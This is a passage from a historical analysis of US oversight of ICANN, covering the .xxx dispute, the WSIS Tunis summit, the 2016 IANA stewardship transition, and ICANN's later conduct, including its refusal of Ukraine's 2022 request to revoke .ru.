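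By then the intervention had somewhat damaged US credibility. Five days after Gallagher's letter, Mueller (2005) wrote in *Emergency resolution on .xxx recall* that Washington was using its power over ICANN in a way that even "the most abject apologists for the system" could not deny. The intervention also hurt ICANN. "We're damned if we do and damned if we don't," Cerf told a reporter. If ICANN dropped .xxx, other countries would conclude that it took orders from Washington, and if it went ahead, it would defy both the US government and several others.

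### The summit and the American position

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a UN process with two main meetings, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. In Geneva, governments could not agree on whether the existing institutions were suitable for running the internet. They asked the UN secretary-general to appoint a Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG), which met four times between November 2004 and June 2005.

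In his speech for the Internet Governance Project, Mueller distinguishes two complaints that many states made at the summit. The first was about sovereignty, since they held that only governments could make public policy for the internet and a Californian non-profit had no right to do so. The second was about equality, because one government had a power over ICANN that the rest lacked. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia demanded a part in managing names and numbers, which alarmed internet engineers and activists, who saw those states as enemies of an open network.

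Brazil's remarks on .xxx show how the two complaints fitted together. Its delegate thought pornography was a matter of public policy, and that the public would wrongly assume governments had approved the domain. He did not object to governments interfering in the decision. On this view, the trouble with Gallagher's letter was that only Washington could send one that ICANN felt unable to refuse.

The United States set out its position before the working group reported. NTIA's *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System*, dated 30 June 2005, committed the government to "maintain its historic role in authorizing changes" to the root zone file. NTIA also recognised that governments had legitimate interests in their own country's domain, and it endorsed ICANN as the technical manager under continued American oversight. It argued that no single venue could deal with the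 whole of internet governance, in effect refusing to hand the subject to the UN. Unlike the White Paper, the statement gave no date for the end of American oversight.

Mueller's Internet Governance Project responded to the statement in *The Future US Role in Internet Governance* (2005). It thanked officials for putting existing policy in writing but argued that the debate had moved on. It first argued that American policy since the White Paper had promised to internationalise control of the naming system and give the lead to people outside government. NTIA justified its continuing role by the need to keep the system secure and stable. Six weeks after the statement, NTIA's head asked ICANN to delay .xxx because of what people would publish under it, which had nothing to do with stability.

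### The European Union changes its position

According to APC, an international network that campaigns on internet policy, the European Union proposed a new intergovernmental body to oversee ICANN about a month before the Tunis meeting. This threatened Washington more than the demands from China or Brazil because it came from allies. The Americans lobbied hard against the proposal. On 7 November Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, and Carlos Gutierrez, the secretary of commerce, wrote to Jack Straw, the foreign secretary of Britain, which held the EU presidency. Their letter called the internet's governance structure and stability "of paramount importance to the United States", according to JURIST's *Rice letter instrumental in keeping US control over internet* (2005).

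The EU did not raise its proposal again at the summit. A press account, reposted in WSIS CS-Plenary's *Read the letter from Condoleeza that won the internet governance battle*, attributes this to Rice's letter, citing European diplomats who spoke privately. Mueller (2005), in *Condi letter*, thought this claim was overstated, because he found only arguments in the letter that American officials had been making since June.

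That is a fair criticism of the headline, though a letter from the secretary of state can change a government's mind without containing a new argument. The consequences of a failed summit may have mattered more. Without an agreement, the department would have kept its contracts and the root zone would have carried on as before. The Europeans could not take the root zone file away from the Americans, so their proposal needed American consent.

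### What the governments agreed

A subcommittee chaired by Masood Khan, Pakistan's ambassador, met seven times between 13 and 15 November to settle the text on internet governance. Nine delegations and regional groups had sent in proposals for the last part, according to the official WSIS report. The result was the Tunis Agenda, which the United Nations described as the first global agreement on key aspects of internet governance. On 17 November, Guadamuz (2005) wrote in *United States keeps the Internet* that the United States had kept control of ICANN and that "there was never really any doubt" it would.

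The chapter on internet governance does not mention ICANN or the United States by name. The governments agreed that the existing arrangements had "worked effectively", but they also adopted several principles that those arrangements did not satisfy.

The most contested of these concerned "roles". The governments defined internet governance as a task for governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles". Authority over public policy was "the sovereign right of States". Companies had an important role in the technical and economic fields, and civil society had one "especially at community level". If ICANN had followed this literally, it could not have decided a case like .xxx, because whether pornography should have its own domain is a question of public policy. Even so, the definition sounded like an endorsement of ICANN's way of working, and Mueller thinks ICANN's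 supporters made a serious mistake by welcoming it.

The governments were much more precise about country domains, agreeing that countries "should not be involved in decisions regarding another country's" top-level domain. This addressed the old fear that the United States might delete an adversary's domain. But NTIA kept authorising changes to other countries' entries, so the promise limited how the United States could use its power without removing that power. On generic domains such as .com and .xxx, the governments recognised only a need for further work and closer cooperation.

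They also agreed that all governments should have "an equal role and responsibility" for international internet governance. A process of "enhanced cooperation", which the secretary-general would start by the end of March 2006, was supposed to let governments act "on an equal footing" on public policy, though not on day-to-day technical work. Nobody defined enhanced cooperation, so an American official could take it to mean more discussion among existing organisations, and a Brazilian official could see it as the first step towards a new organisation.

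The Internet Governance Forum was the one new institution. It would bring together governments, companies, engineers and campaigners to discuss any public policy issue about the internet, including the management of names and numbers. It could make recommendations "where appropriate". Its founders specified that it would be non-binding, would have "no oversight function", and would not replace any existing body or take part in the internet's daily operation. The secretary-general was to review within five years whether it should continue.

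The Forum first met in Athens in November 2006 and again in Rio de Janeiro a year later. At the Rio meeting, Brazil proposed a new international agency with civil society representatives, according to a UN newsletter quoted by Olivera, Proto and Ausloos (2012) in *Information Society*. The chairman's official summary alluded to a debate about governments' powers in ICANN but left out the proposals and who had made them. So the Forum gave critics of American control a place to make their case in public but no way to get a decision.

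### Whose model was it?

Some critics argue more broadly that talk of multistakeholder governance served American dominance. Madeline Carr made a version of this criticism in a 2015 article. The word "multistakeholder" suggests that everyone has a say, which draws attention away from the one government that held the contracts. When other states asked for a share of control, American officials could reply that they were protecting companies and citizens from governments, and activists who distrusted China or Saudi Arabia had reason to agree.

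Part of the charge is that only people with money and education become stakeholders in practice, an argument that Olivera and her colleagues repeat. By their count, companies, trade associations and internet non-profits made up most of the organisations at the Forum's first two meetings. The count is weak evidence because the two participant lists used different criteria, but the argument is plausible. Anyone who wanted to follow the .xxx case in person had to travel to Cape Town, Mar del Plata, Luxembourg, Vancouver, Wellington and Lisbon.

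Mueller also dislikes the word "multistakeholder", for almost the opposite reason. He thinks ICANN's supporters chose a vague, friendly label to avoid telling governments that the private model was meant to reduce the power of every state. ICANN's bylaws allowed the board to reject any government's advice, including American advice, as long as it gave reasons. Gallagher had no vote on .xxx and had to write a letter, and the domain's American opponents eventually lost.

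This is a good defence of the design, but it does not describe 2005 very well. Other governments could only advise, and their complaints in Luxembourg had not taken the .xxx contract off the agenda, whereas Gallagher's letter did so within days. The American government could have kept any domain out of the root, so ICANN's rules limited it only as far as it chose to respect them.

Mueller, like Brazil, objected to American control, but Brazil wanted governments to share the oversight and he wanted no government to have it. The .xxx case favours his remedy, at least for anyone who thinks ICANN should not judge content. In its 2006 review, the Internet Governance Project argued that no single government could keep domestic politics out of its supervision of ICANN. A council of governments would have brought in the domestic politics of all its members, and judging by the letters ICANN received,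 it would probably have rejected .xxx sooner.

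## The transfer of stewardship, 2012–2016

After the Tunis summit, the Commerce Department loosened its supervision of ICANN but kept control of the root zone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016), a lighter agreement replaced the 1998 memorandum in 2006. An "Affirmation of Commitments" followed in 2009, under which both sides accepted scrutiny by review boards and either could leave at any time. Under a separate contract for the IANA functions, NTIA still approved every change to the root zone. A new version of that contract began in October 2012, and NTIA could extend it until September 2019. Less than eighteen months later, NTIA announced that it wanted to give up its role.

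### The Dubai conference

In December 2012 the members of the ITU met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty last updated in 1988 that sets rules between national telephone networks. The ITU had promised to work by consensus and to leave the internet out of the treaty, according to *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Strickling* (2012). Lawrence Strickling, who ran NTIA, gave this speech in Washington on the day the conference ended.

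Some governments brought the internet into the negotiations anyway. Terry Kramer, the American ambassador to the conference, said that several proposals would have given governments control over internet names and addresses (quoted in Corwin 2012, *State Dept WCIT Briefing/ITR Signatories*). The final text was much milder. According to the ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed*, states would "endeavour" to keep their networks secure and to limit unsolicited bulk messages, and the delegates added a sentence that excluded content from the treaty.

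The United States still rejected the new ITU regulations. Inside Global Tech's *New ITU Regulations Face En Masse Rejection* (2012) lists its objections to the articles on security and spam and to a resolution that foresaw a greater role for the ITU in internet governance. A government has to examine messages to identify spam, so even a mild clause could be used to justify censorship.

Consensus finally broke down over the preamble. Several countries wanted a line recognising states' right of access to international telecommunication services. Others replied that human rights belong to individuals. The chairman called a vote, and the delegates approved the line.

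By the ITU's count, 89 of the 144 states entitled to sign did so on the last day, compared with 112 in 1988. The United States, Britain, Canada and more than 50 others did not, though the ITU said some of them only wanted to consult their capitals first. The ITU's list of signatories includes China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Korea. The ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, said the signatories represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those not yet online.

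The legal effect was small, because the 1988 treaty continued to apply to the countries that stayed out. The political result worried Washington more. Strickling divided countries into three groups. Some supported the private model, and a fairly small number of authoritarian states would never accept it. The rest wanted economic growth and help with problems such as spam and child pornography. They had no great loyalty to the ITU, but it was "the one global institution they know the best". He wanted to win these countries over by spending more on the Internet Governance Forum and by helping them take part in bodies like ICANN. He did not suggest giving up the IANA contract.

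Other governments had already told the Americans that the contract was the problem. Mueller told Hendrix that in Dubai these governments were "beating the US over the head with the contradiction" between its preaching about private governance and its special power over ICANN.

### Snowden, Montevideo and São Paulo

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, which showed that the agency was collecting communications on an enormous scale worldwide. The IANA contract had nothing to do with this, since the root zone is a public file and checking changes to it gave NTIA no access to anybody's messages. Mueller accepts that the two were separate but thinks it was not entirely unfair to link them politically. The American case for keeping the contract had always rested on the claim that the United States could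 be trusted with a power that others lacked, and Snowden's documents made it much harder for friendly governments to defend that claim at home.

Mueller describes two reactions. Some governments wanted more national control over the internet within their borders. Others, including Brazil and several in Europe, focused on getting the United States out of ICANN, as did many campaigners. In Mueller's paraphrase, Brazil believed in sovereignty, but if the Americans wanted a multistakeholder institution, they should be consistent and leave it.

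On 7 October 2013 the organisations that coordinate the internet's technical infrastructure issued the Montevideo Statement. They called for "accelerating the globalization of ICANN and IANA functions", and for a system in which all stakeholders, "including all governments, participate on an equal footing". They borrowed the phrase "equal footing" from Tunis, where governments had promised it only to each other. The statement was awkward for NTIA, which had justified its role by the need to keep the system stable, because the organisations that kept it stable were now asking for a change. ICANN, NTIA's own contractor, published the request.

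Brazil then called a conference in São Paulo, NETmundial, to discuss surveillance and the future of internet governance. Speakers lined up in separate queues for governments, business and civil society, and the chair called on each queue in turn, so ministers had no priority over campaigners. Mueller regards NETmundial as the high point of multistakeholder governance. It was also a striking change for Brazil, which had proposed a new international agency at the Rio forum in 2007 and had signed the Dubai treaty.

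The conference took place in April 2014, about six weeks after NTIA's announcement, but the prospect of it probably helps explain why the United States moved in March. Brazil had been planning the conference since the previous autumn, and American officials knew they would have to defend the contract there if they still held it.

### NTIA's terms

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced its "intent to transition key Internet domain name functions to the global multistakeholder community". It asked ICANN to bring the interested parties together to write a plan. The plan needed broad support, and it had to meet four conditions:

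- support and enhance the multistakeholder model;
- maintain the security, stability and resiliency of the DNS;
- meet the needs and expectations of the customers and partners of the IANA services around the world;
- maintain the openness of the internet.

NTIA added that it would not accept "a government-led or an inter-governmental organization solution". It cited resolutions from both houses of Congress supporting the multistakeholder model.

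The four conditions are so general that many different plans could have met them, and NTIA would judge whether a plan did. The refusal was much more precise. Washington would give up its privilege only if no other government took it over, which ruled out the ITU, the council of governments that some states had wanted in 2005, and any new treaty body.

Touré still welcomed the announcement. In a statement reprinted in CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014), he praised a model "free from regulation by any one government". NTIA meant to go much further by excluding all governments from the oversight role.

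Putting ICANN in charge of the process created a conflict of interest, because ICANN stood to gain the most from losing its supervisor. Mueller warned at the time, in a comment CircleID quoted, that ICANN wanted autonomy like any other organisation and that others would have to "keep it in check".

### Separate plans for names, numbers and protocols

A coordination group of 30 people from 13 communities ran the work and asked the users of each IANA function what should replace the American contract. The five regional registries that hand out blocks of addresses wrote the plan for numbers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open group of engineers who write the internet's technical standards, wrote the plan for protocols.

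The registries and the IETF both finished their proposals in January 2015. They were quick because they made their own policies outside ICANN, which only kept their lists for them. They already had agreements with ICANN and could complain, or go elsewhere, if it did the job badly. The registries proposed their own contract with ICANN that defined service levels and set up a committee to review performance. The IETF proposed keeping the arrangements that had worked for more than a decade.

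Names were harder because ICANN both made the policy and carried it out. Once NTIA left, ICANN would be supervising itself. The working group on names had 19 appointed members, and another 115 people joined its meetings and mailing lists. According to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*, the group first proposed a new company, "Contract Co", to take over the American side of the contract. After receiving many comments, it offered four models. Two gave oversight to an outside company or trust, and two kept it inside ICANN.

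Each approach had a serious weakness. An outside company could dismiss ICANN, but somebody would have to supervise the company, and anyone who captured it would control the root. If oversight stayed inside ICANN, ICANN could ignore complaints.

The group's final plan, submitted in June 2015, combined the two. ICANN would take over NTIA's role supervising the IANA functions, and a new ICANN affiliate, later named Public Technical Identifiers, would do the clerical work under contract to ICANN. A committee of customers would monitor the service, and a wider team would periodically review the affiliate's performance. If performance was poor enough, the review could lead to separating the IANA functions from ICANN. The affiliate gave the names community a way to separate its service from ICANN, which the registries and the IETF already had.

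Nobody took over NTIA's check on individual changes to the root zone. ICANN and Verisign tested its removal for 90 days in 2016 by running two versions of the system side by side, one without NTIA's authorisation step. Both versions produced identical root zone files throughout the test. This fits the record, since NTIA is not known to have refused any change that ICANN sent it, though the possibility of a refusal had been enough to influence ICANN's handling of .xxx.

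### Powers over ICANN

NTIA had not listed accountability among its conditions. People in ICANN's own community raised it within weeks of the announcement, because the American contract was the only thing ICANN's board had reason to fear. NTIA agreed, and in February 2015 Strickling told the Senate that accountability and the transfer plan were "directly linked" and that the community had to settle both before any transfer.

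A second working group published three drafts of its plan in 2015 and a final version in February 2016. The plan centered on a new legal body, the Empowered Community, made up of ICANN's main constituent groups. The community would be an unincorporated association under California law with the sole right to appoint and remove ICANN's directors. California law gives such a body rights against the corporation, so the community could go to court if the board refused to accept a director's removal.

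The community would also have the power to:

- reject ICANN's budget, the budget for the IANA functions, and its strategic and operating plans;
- reject changes to ordinary bylaws, and approve or refuse changes to a protected set of "fundamental" ones, which would also need the votes of three quarters of the board;
- remove a single director or recall the whole board;
- reject the board's decisions on reviews of the IANA functions, including on separation;
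- start an independent review with a binding result, and inspect ICANN's books.

The community could not use these powers quickly. Someone had to file a petition, and the groups had to consult each other and the board before they could vote to use a power. The designers wanted the powers to be a threat, as NTIA's had been. But NTIA had acted alone and could send a letter in a day, while the community needed registries, trademark lawyers and ordinary users to agree. The change from advisory to binding reviews was simpler. Under the new bylaws, an applicant in ICM's position would no longer depend on the board's willingness to follow a ruling.

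The group tested its proposals against 37 possible crises, including ICANN's insolvency, its capture by one faction, and an attempt by its board to hand its duties to someone else.

The role of governments caused the sharpest disagreement. The Governmental Advisory Committee could join the Empowered Community, but it could not take part when the community challenged a board decision based on the committee's advice. The board would need a 60% vote to reject the committee's advice, but not if even one government had formally objected to that advice. Several governments filed a minority statement against these rules. In early 2016, the committee neither supported the plan nor opposed sending it forward.

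Governments as a group inherited little from Washington. They got a vote in the community, with conditions, and their advice became somewhat harder to ignore if they all agreed. Given how differently Britain, Canada, Sweden and Brazil had reacted to .xxx, full agreement on anything controversial would be rare.

### The fight in Congress and the courts

Congress tried to slow the transfer almost from the start. In May 2014 the House of Representatives voted 245–177 to bar NTIA from giving up its role until the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had studied the transfer. The final defence law omitted this provision. A week after the first vote, the House also voted 229–178 to forbid NTIA to spend money on the transfer. This restriction became law for the 2015 budget year, and Congress renewed it for 2016.

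The restrictions made it difficult for NTIA to let the contract lapse when its first term ended in September 2015, and the working groups were not ready by then in any case. NTIA extended the contract for one year, to 30 September 2016. The second spending ban ended on the same day. Congress had specified that the ban would not apply in the following budget year, so a temporary budget that carried over the old terms would not have extended it.

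A more moderate group in Congress wanted to examine the transfer without stopping it. In June 2015 the House passed a revised DOTCOM Act by 378–25. The bill would have required NTIA to certify that the plan met the agency's own conditions, and would then have given Congress 30 legislative days to review the plan before the contract could end. The bill went to a Senate committee, and the Senate had not passed it by the time the contract expired.

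ICANN's board sent the finished plan to Washington on 10 March 2016. NTIA commissioned an independent review from Harvard's Berkman Center, consulted other agencies, and on 9 June declared that the plan met its conditions. The day before, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had introduced the Protecting Internet Freedom Act. The bill would have forbidden the transfer unless Congress expressly allowed it by law, and would have required a guarantee that the United States owned .gov and .mil outright and permanently. Sean Duffy, who had proposed the spending ban in 2014, introduced the same bill in the House. According to Mueller, Cruz argued that the Obama administration was handing the internet to Russia and China.

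Technology companies, business groups and many civil society organisations backed the transfer. Seven public interest groups put a joint statement of support on the record of a Senate hearing in May (*Senate Hearing 114-546*). Some Republicans also supported the transfer, and Mueller remembers the nationalists as a minority in the Senate then. House appropriators voted to renew the spending ban for 2017, but their bill had not become law by the end of September.

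Four states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge in Texas refused to issue an injunction, as AFP (2016) reported in *US cuts cord on internet oversight*. The refusal removed the last obstacle to the transfer, though it did not necessarily settle whether the states were right about the law.

The contract expired on 1 October 2016. ICANN (2016) promised that internet users would notice no difference. The US government's oldest power, approving changes to the root zone, lasted until 20 October because it came from the agreement with Verisign, not from the contract with ICANN. NTIA released Verisign from its duty to get this approval on that day, according to NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016).

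### Why Washington let go

NTIA said it was keeping a promise. *Update on the IANA Transition* (2016) called the transfer the last step in a commitment "supported by three Administrations". This is accurate, since the White Paper had promised a withdrawal by 2000 and the policy had survived changes of party, but it does not explain why the government acted in 2014, more than thirteen years after the deadline. NTIA's reason for the timing was that ICANN had "matured". That is hard to accept in full, because Mueller says that distrust of ICANN had been a main reason for American control and that ICANN reformed its accountability only as a condition of the transfer.

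Mueller himself thinks the government wanted to end the contradiction that other governments kept pointing out, and that officials came to believe the best way to do so was to keep their original promise. This explains the timing better, because the complaint became much louder in Dubai and louder still after Snowden's disclosures. But Dubai alone was apparently not enough, since Strickling came home proposing to persuade the undecided countries while leaving the contract in place. Mueller is also vague about how officials changed their minds, saying only that the administration "somehow" became convinced.

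Kal Raustiala, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, saw the transfer as a way of protecting the private model from governments. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that giving up "a vestige of U.S. control" was a shrewd way for Washington to keep the internet open, diverse and resilient. His article *Governing the Internet* (2017) draws on the work of G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist who argues that a dominant state can make the order it prefers last longer by accepting limits on its own power, because weaker states then have less reason to fear that order or replace it.

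NTIA's terms are good evidence for this view. Its announcement restricted what kind of body could succeed it, and two years later NTIA checked the finished plan against that rule. The US would not have needed the rule if it had only wanted to keep its word or stop being embarrassed. Brazil's behaviour also fits. It was the kind of country Strickling had hoped to win over, and within eighteen months of signing the Dubai treaty it was hosting a conference where ministers queued to speak like everyone else.

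Another scholarly article, *The crucial and contested global public good*, names greater accountability among the main motives. But the demand for accountability came from the community after the decision, and NTIA then adopted it as a condition. It looks more like a concession by ICANN than a reason for the American offer.

The most convincing account combines Mueller's explanation of the timing with Raustiala's explanation of the terms. The United States was also giving up little in practice. It had never refused a request under the contract, and American companies dominated the internet with or without the contract. When President Obama answered European critics in 2015, halfway through the process, by saying "We have owned the Internet," he evidently did not feel that he was surrendering it.

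Nobody forced the United States to make the transfer, and, as in 2005, no other government could have taken the root zone from it. The danger was that more of the undecided countries would turn to the ITU for everything else, and they could cite the contract as a respectable reason. Washington gave up a power it hardly used in order to keep a system that suited it, so the transfer is a poor example of a hegemon in decline.

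### What the opponents predicted

The critics had a stronger case than the slogan about Russia and China suggests. They mainly argued that NTIA's role was a form of insurance. The Congressional Research Service described it as a "backstop" that let the government step in if ICANN went bankrupt, stopped doing its job or fell under the control of one faction. Such a safeguard may be worth keeping even if it has never been used, so the absence of any American veto was weak evidence that the role was unnecessary.

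They also argued that the decision could not be undone. The new accountability powers had never been used, and the community had put off difficult subjects such as human rights and which country's law should govern ICANN's contracts until after the transfer. Waiting a year or two would do little harm, they said, and NTIA could extend the contract until 2019. Supporters answered that another delay would convince other countries that the United States had never meant to give up its role, which would strengthen the governments that wanted UN control. Both sides were guessing about how foreign governments would react. On risk alone, the advocates of delay had a reasonable point, since a backstop is most useful while its replacement is untried.

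Some critics worried that the transfer would be unlawful, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property. If the root zone file belonged to the government, NTIA could not give it away by letting a contract lapse. In 2000 government auditors had found it unclear whether the Commerce Department had the authority to transfer such property, if there was any. NTIA replied that the contract involved no government property and that an agency may stop buying a service when it no longer needs it.

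The most alarming prediction concerned censorship. Gordon Crovitz, a Wall Street Journal columnist, called the summer of 2016 "make or break for the internet as we know it" and wrote that the administration was giving authoritarian governments a power they had always wanted, to censor websites everywhere, even for Americans. There was a real worry behind this, because Snowden's disclosures had made the American position less popular, foreign governments were pressing for more influence, and the United States, the only government that could block them, was giving up its role.

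Mueller objected that American oversight "was never intended to safeguard Internet freedom" and that the Commerce Department had refused to write protection for free expression into the arrangement. The .xxx case supports his claim because Washington intervened there over content.

Several of these predictions were specific enough to test:

- If governments were going to capture ICANN, the signs would be visible. The IANA functions might move to a treaty body, ICANN might leave California, or its board might start treating governments' advice as an order.
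- If authoritarian states were going to censor the web through the root, someone would have to delete or refuse a top-level domain because of its content. The other route would be ICANN's contracts with the registries, which anyone can read.
- If the United States was going to lose .mil or .gov, everyone would know at once. NTIA had asked ICANN for written assurances in June 2016, and ICANN agreed not to reassign either domain without NTIA's express written approval. Critics wanted a binding contract.
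- If ICANN was going to fail financially or neglect the root, registries would notice within days.

The argument about insurance is much harder to test. Years without a crisis would not show that the Empowered Community could handle one, just as the years before 2016 did not show that NTIA could. Any loss of US influence inside ICANN would also be hard to measure, because that influence had worked mostly through other people's expectations.

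Supporters of the transfer predicted that once the United States gave up stewardship, governments that wanted intergovernmental control would lose their best argument for it. After the contract expired, the Congressional Research Service (2016) advised Congress to watch the coming telecommunications conferences for signs that some countries were still seeking it.

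## ICANN since the transfer

As ICANN had promised, internet users noticed no change when the contract expired in October 2016. The critics' more specific predictions have not come true. ICANN is still in California, no treaty body has taken over the IANA functions, the United States still has .gov and .mil, and nobody has removed a top-level domain because of what people published under it. But the US government gave up less than either side tended to claim in 2016, and the powers it kept may partly explain these outcomes.

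### What Washington kept

Some American legal control over ICANN survived the transfer because ICANN is a California non-profit. American courts can hear claims against it, American sanctions bind it, and the state's attorney general supervises it as he would a charity. The New Republic's *The U.S. Is About To Relinquish Control of the Internet's Address Book*, published the day after NTIA announced its plan in 2014, had predicted that "the last remaining legal vestige of American control" would soon vanish.

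The attorney general has used that position. In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the registry for .org, which many charities depend on, to the private equity firm Ethos Capital for $1.135 billion. The sale needed ICANN's consent, and on 15 April 2020 Xavier Becerra, then California's attorney general, wrote urging it to refuse. The board did so two weeks later. Charities and several veterans of ICANN, including Esther Dyson, had campaigned against the sale for months, so the letter may not have been decisive. Still, it closely resembles Gallagher's letter about .xxx, because in both cases an official with legal authority over ICANN wrote to it shortly before a vote and never had to use that authority.

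American courts have also had to decide whether a foreign country could keep its domain. Victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran asked the courts to make ICANN hand over .ir. The US government opposed the request, and a federal appeals court refused it in August 2016 because a seizure would hurt other people who relied on the domain and on ICANN.

US sanctions could also affect how the naming system is run. In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, the treaty court in The Hague that tries war crimes. *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (Tulsa Today, 2026) contains the department's statement. Americans may not provide the court with funds, goods or services without an exemption. The Treasury exempted certain cloud and software services, and gave the court a further 180-day exemption, which the government can adjust, for maintaining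 its operations. The department did not mention ICANN, but the court's website is at icc-cpi.int, and the IANA staff run the registry for .int, a domain for treaty organisations. Keeping the court's name in that registry could count as a service to a sanctioned body unless an exemption covers it. In 2018 a working group of ICANN's participants had recommended that ICANN seek a general licence to protect its work from such conflicts with sanctions.

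The Commerce Department also kept its cooperative agreement with Verisign, which grew out of the 1993 agreement with Network Solutions. John (2024), writing on a mailing list for network operators, said Verisign still produces the root zone under this agreement. That seems out of date, because Verisign now does the work under its 2016 contract with ICANN. The government's agreement mainly concerns .com. It caps the wholesale price of a .com name, and since 2018 the government has let Verisign raise that price by up to 7% a year in four of every six years.

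Control over individual .com sites does not depend on this agreement. Verisign is an American company, so American courts can order it to redirect any .com name. In February 2012, under a warrant from Maryland, it redirected bodog.com, a gambling site whose owner had registered the name through a Canadian company. The transfer did not change the courts' power, which gave anyone worried about American control over what people publish more cause for concern than the IANA contract did.

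Finally, US agencies still run three of the thirteen root servers.

These powers are clumsier than the one NTIA gave up. Before the transfer, one official at the Commerce Department could have held up a change to the root zone. Now the US government would need a court order, a sanctions decision or a new law to do so. Most of these are general powers over American companies that were not designed for the domain name system.

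### The 2018 inquiry

In June 2018, less than two years after the transfer, the Trump administration's NTIA published 23 questions about its international internet policy, including "Should the IANA Stewardship Transition be unwound?" David Redl, who ran the agency, had told a House subcommittee in March that it would be "very difficult to put the genie back in the bottle". But Senator Cruz had held up Redl's confirmation over the transfer, and Redl had promised to look into it.

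The Register's *US govt mulls snatching back full control of the internet's domain name* (2018) suggested that NTIA had another motive for asking the question, probably to put pressure on ICANN over Whois, the public directory of contact details that ICANN made registrants publish. After the European Union's new privacy law came into force in May 2018, companies that sold domain names risked large fines for publishing their customers' details, so ICANN had to let them hide most of this information.

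Froomkin had accused Washington of imposing this publication rule through ICANN without a law, and a European law largely undid it. The old contract would probably not have saved the directory, because the fines fell on the companies selling the names and NTIA could not have protected them. NTIA argued for access to the data but did not reverse the transfer. It made its case through ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, where the United States was one government among many.

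### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to cut Russia out of the domain name system. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister for digital transformation, wrote to Göran Marby, then ICANN's chief executive. He asked ICANN to revoke .ru, its Cyrillic equivalent .рф, and .su, the old Soviet domain that Russians still use. He also asked it to help revoke the security certificates of sites under those domains and to shut down the root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He argued that Russia was using these sites for propaganda and cyberattacks. Ukraine separately asked RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates numerical addresses in Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw the addresses of its Russian members.

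Marby refused on 2 March. He explained that ICANN's policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domains on its own initiative. IANA staff act on requests from authorised people in the country concerned, so they would not act on one from a foreign government. Other companies issue security certificates, and ICANN had no power to revoke them. Independent operators run the root server machines. Marby added that ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions and that its usefulness depended on everyone trusting it to stay neutral. RIPE NCC also refused.

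The refusal was easier to defend because deleting .ru would probably have failed. Resolvers outside Russia would have dropped .ru from their caches within about two days, and foreigners would have lost access to Russian sites, including those of the government's opponents. Inside Russia, the authorities had been preparing a national copy of the domain name system under a 2019 law and could have kept .ru working, so Russians would still have seen state propaganda on it. Other governments would also have learned that they could lose their domains in a war. Froomkin had predicted in 2000 that such a deletion would work at most once.

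A group of engineers, campaigners and European politicians disagreed with part of ICANN's position. In an open letter that March, they accepted that removing a whole country's domain was disproportionate, but thought the people who run the internet should be able to act against military and propaganda sites. They proposed a new body to list such sites, so that networks could choose to block them. This would have kept the judgement about content out of the root zone, where one decision applies to everybody.

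Supporters of the transfer can reasonably argue that it helped ICANN here. If NTIA had still approved each change, Ukraine could have taken its request to the Commerce Department, and a refusal would have looked like American policy towards Russia. Instead, ICANN could cite a rule that had nothing to do with the war. Governments had accepted the same principle in Tunis, when they agreed to stay out of decisions about each other's country domains.

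However, Ukraine had no power over ICANN, and there is no public sign that the United States backed the request. The Treasury's exemptions from its sanctions on Russia that April included domain name registration. So ICANN showed that it could refuse a sympathetic government with a strong moral claim, but it has not had to refuse the United States.

### Independent review and .africa

After US oversight ended, ICANN needed others to hold it to account. Reviews of its clerical work have caused little trouble. According to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*, the board accepted the reviewers' four recommendations in September 2025, and ICANN's planners later gave all four the highest priority. Disputes over new top-level domains have been much harder to resolve.

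Sophia Bekele, who heads the DotConnectAfrica group, has been ICANN's most persistent critic. Her organisation applied for .africa in the 2012 round of new domains, competing with a South African applicant backed by the African Union. In 2013 the Governmental Advisory Committee advised ICANN to reject DotConnectAfrica's application, and the board stopped it. DotConnectAfrica asked for an independent review and won in July 2015. The panel found that the board had broken ICANN's bylaws, largely because it had followed the committee's advice without asking for the reasons.

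The panel did not award .africa to anyone. ICANN resumed its evaluation of DotConnectAfrica, which failed to show that it had the required support from African governments. ICANN then gave the domain to the rival applicant, and .africa entered the root zone in February 2017.

DotConnectAfrica had meanwhile sued in California. All applicants had signed away their right to take ICANN to court, and during the review DotConnectAfrica's lawyers had argued that the panel's decision had to be binding because no court was open to them. The panel had agreed. Applying a doctrine called judicial estoppel, the California courts held that DotConnectAfrica could not win on that argument and then contradict it by suing. Bekele says the lawsuit uncovered misconduct by ICANN's staff, which no court ever examined at trial. She finds the result especially unfair because, as she tells it in *The IRP Docket Speaks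 Louder Than Theory* on CircleID, her lawyers had told the panel the truth.

She argues that her case is part of a pattern, and gives several other examples:

- Dot Registry, a company that wanted .inc, .llc and .llp, won its review and an order for ICANN to pay $235,000 in fees, but did not get the domains.
- Namecheap, a company that sells domain names, won a complaint about ICANN's lack of openness over some registry contracts, and the contracts stayed as they were.
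- The review over .persiangulf ended in January 2026 after eleven years and more than $274,000 in panel fees, when it emerged that the claimant had ceased to exist as a company in 2018.

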